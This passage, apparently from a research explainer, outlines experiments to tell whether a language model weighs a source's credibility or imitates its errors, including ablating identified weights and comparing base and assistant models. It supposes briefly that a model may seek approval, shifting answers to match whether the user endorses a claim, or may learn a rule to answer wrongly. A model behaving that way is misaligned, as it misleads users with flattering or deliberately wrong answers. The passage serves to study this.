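- If it has inferred a rule to answer wrongly, both kinds of unrelated question should suffer equally under either author.
- If it seeks approval, its answers about the claims should depend on whether the user endorses or doubts them.

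Researchers need to separate questions about an author's claims from questions about other subjects, because the effects of weighing evidence and imitation could cancel out. A disreputable author might make a model less likely to believe the author's false claims but more likely to repeat popular myths about other subjects. Average accuracy could then be the same as with a reputable author, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the source didn't matter.

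With an open model, researchers could then repeat the experiment after removing the weights that Shapira and colleagues identified. If weighing evidence and imitation depend on different weights, removing these should make the model less likely to accept the medical reference work's claims but just as likely to take on the rumour-monger's other mistakes. Researchers could also compare a base model with the assistant built from it to find out which of these tendencies post-training weakens.
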